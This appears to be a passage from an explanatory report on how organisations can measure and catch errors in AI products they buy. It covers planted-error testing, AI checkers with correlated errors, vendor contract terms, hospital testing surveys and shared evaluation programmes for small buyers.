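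The result also helps to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers who catch 60% of errors find 12 real ones in a month, there were probably about 20, of which about eight went unnoticed.

Airports have long done something similar. Many insert images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags and record whether the screeners notice (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take further training.

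Planted errors may also make reviewers better at their job, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays and revealed the answer after each one, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no increase in false alarms.

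However, the benefit was fairly specific. When students had to look for either a T or an O, they improved more on the letter that the researchers planted more often. Planting wrong amounts may therefore do little to help an employee notice a wrong bank account. The measured catch rate will also be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, as some of the airport images probably are because they have visible flaws. If the company stops planting errors, its reviewers may become less alert again, so the measured rate would no longer apply.

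### Using a second AI model as the checker

AI checkers are much cheaper than people and can catch many errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best one, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors for about $0.30 per paper, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

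*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found a similar range in other fields. The best system caught 71% of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Two open-weight models adapted for reviewing machine-learning papers caught less than 3% in each field. A buyer therefore can't assume that a product sold as a checker works, and should test it with planted errors too.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, so neither the 71% nor the 93% in his test accounts for them. The systems in his comparison made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers. Many of these must have been duplicates, and some probably identified real flaws in the original papers, but a person would have to sort through them.

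A checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose the invoice software and a second model each give the wrong answer for 10% of possible duplicate invoices, and a person settles every disagreement. If the errors are independent, both models will be wrong about only 1% of the invoices. But if the second model is also wrong about half of the invoices the software gets wrong, both will be wrong about 5%. The two models would also agree on 90% of invoices instead of 82%, so the less useful checker would look more reassuring.

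Different AI models often make the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Using another vendor's model to check the first one's work therefore helps less than one might expect.

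*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same problem in two kinds of AI judge, even after the researchers switched to more powerful versions. Some of the shared errors may have come from unstated conventions among the human raters, which neither kind of judge could have known.

The evidence from forecasting that different models make the same errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. But when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction, so some of the correlation would remain even if the models had nothing else in common.

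These results are compatible with Litvak's, in which pooling several models helped a great deal. Different models catch some different errors, but pooling them still leaves the errors they all miss, so people should also check cases that an AI checker does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated errors in US food aid payments and compared human review of AI-flagged cases alone with a combination of flagged-case review and ordinary review. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target using flagged cases alone and 25 met it using the combination. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but in other settings too, ordinary review can find errors that the AI did not flag.

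### When many organisations fail together

Shared errors also matter when many organisations buy similar systems. In another part of their study, Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used an AI model to rank the same applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had picked its interviewees at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

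Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. The rest could not avoid the model's mistake by applying to other employers that used the same model. Similarly, a vendor's faulty update can reach hundreds of hospitals on the same day, and they will not notice anything unusual if they compare their results with each other. Each organisation therefore needs some cases with answers that did not come from AI to check its system against.

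### What to ask of vendors

Much of this testing is easier with the vendor's help, and a buyer has the most leverage to secure that help before signing the contract. Four terms are worth asking for.

| Term | What the vendor provides | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | The cases, definition of an error and results behind each advertised figure | Some cases may be confidential, or have to stay secret so that nobody trains a model on them |
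| Version notices | A version number, and warning of each update with time to retest | Urgent security fixes can't wait |
| Error reports | Prompt notice of serious errors found by any customer | The vendor has to rely on other customers to report them |
| Audit rights | Permission to test the product, bring in outside testers and publish the results | The vendor may fear unfair tests or the loss of trade secrets |

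Forrester advises buyers to ask whether anyone independent has audited the vendor's accuracy claims, and to treat a refusal or vague answer as a significant risk. It also recommends that contracts define what counts as a reportable error and set a threshold that triggers a review by both sides. Forrester sells advice on this subject, but the suggestions are sensible.

Information about AI errors does not spread well at present. According to Rao and colleagues, there is no central body to report AI incidents to, each public database uses its own criteria, and the incidents people hear about are often those that made the news. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent a vendor from sharing records. A contract can specify in advance what the vendor may share, such as a description of the error without the customer's name.

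### How many organisations test

US hospitals are relatively well studied, and most say they test their AI systems. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of hospitals that use AI or other statistical models to make predictions about patients or operations.

| 2024 survey | Tested any models | Tested all or most models | Respondent did not know |
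|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year. But the survey relied on hospitals' own answers and did not measure how good the tests were. It went to the person who knew most about each hospital's computer systems, so the number who did not know is worrying. About half of the hospitals did not respond. The researchers adjusted for differences in size and location, but hospitals that tested their models may still have been more likely to respond.

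The figure is lower for tests on a hospital's own data. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in 2023 data, 61% of hospitals with predictive AI models had tested their accuracy this way, and 44% had tested for bias. Some hospitals may therefore count a test on other hospitals' patients as testing a model, though such a test could have missed the problems with Epic's first sepsis model.

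NIST's guidance offers a structure for this work but does not set a limit on acceptable errors. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the management of AI risks into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and warns that its actions are not a checklist. NIST is revising the framework and took comments on the TEVV-Athlon draft until 6 October 2026.

### What a small buyer can afford

Only large organisations may be able to do all this. In the hospital survey, Chang and colleagues found that hospitals belonging to a larger system were more likely to test models locally than independent hospitals were. The dermatology practice that paid accessiBe $490 a year could hardly have spent weeks testing the product.

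A small firm does not always need to check all 150 cases. Checking them at five minutes each takes 12 and a half hours, but a bad system's errors often show up much sooner. If a product gets 10% of cases wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in the first 30 is about 96%. The firm can also skip most of the procedure when errors do little damage and are easy to reverse. When an error could injure someone or empty a bank account, a firm that can't check 150 cases has no good way of knowing whether the risk of using the system is acceptable.

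Organisations can also find failures through shared testing. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data that their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, an organisation that contributes a dataset and a task gets a comparison of how well leading models do on the task. Small clinics or law firms that couldn't assemble a dataset alone could in principle do so together.

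The programme is still narrow. It started with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and it tests models rather than the products built on them, which are what small firms buy. Trade associations, insurers and hospital networks could run similar tests on products, but they would need vendors to cooperate, and some may not. The largest legal research companies, for example, stayed out of Vals AI's comparison.

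A shared test also can't reproduce each buyer's conditions. Four health systems, for example, needed different thresholds for the same sepsis model. If every small buyer picks the product that wins the same test, they will all be exposed to that product's errors. Buyers can best use the shared result to choose a product, and each can then spend its 12 and a half hours testing that product on its own cases.
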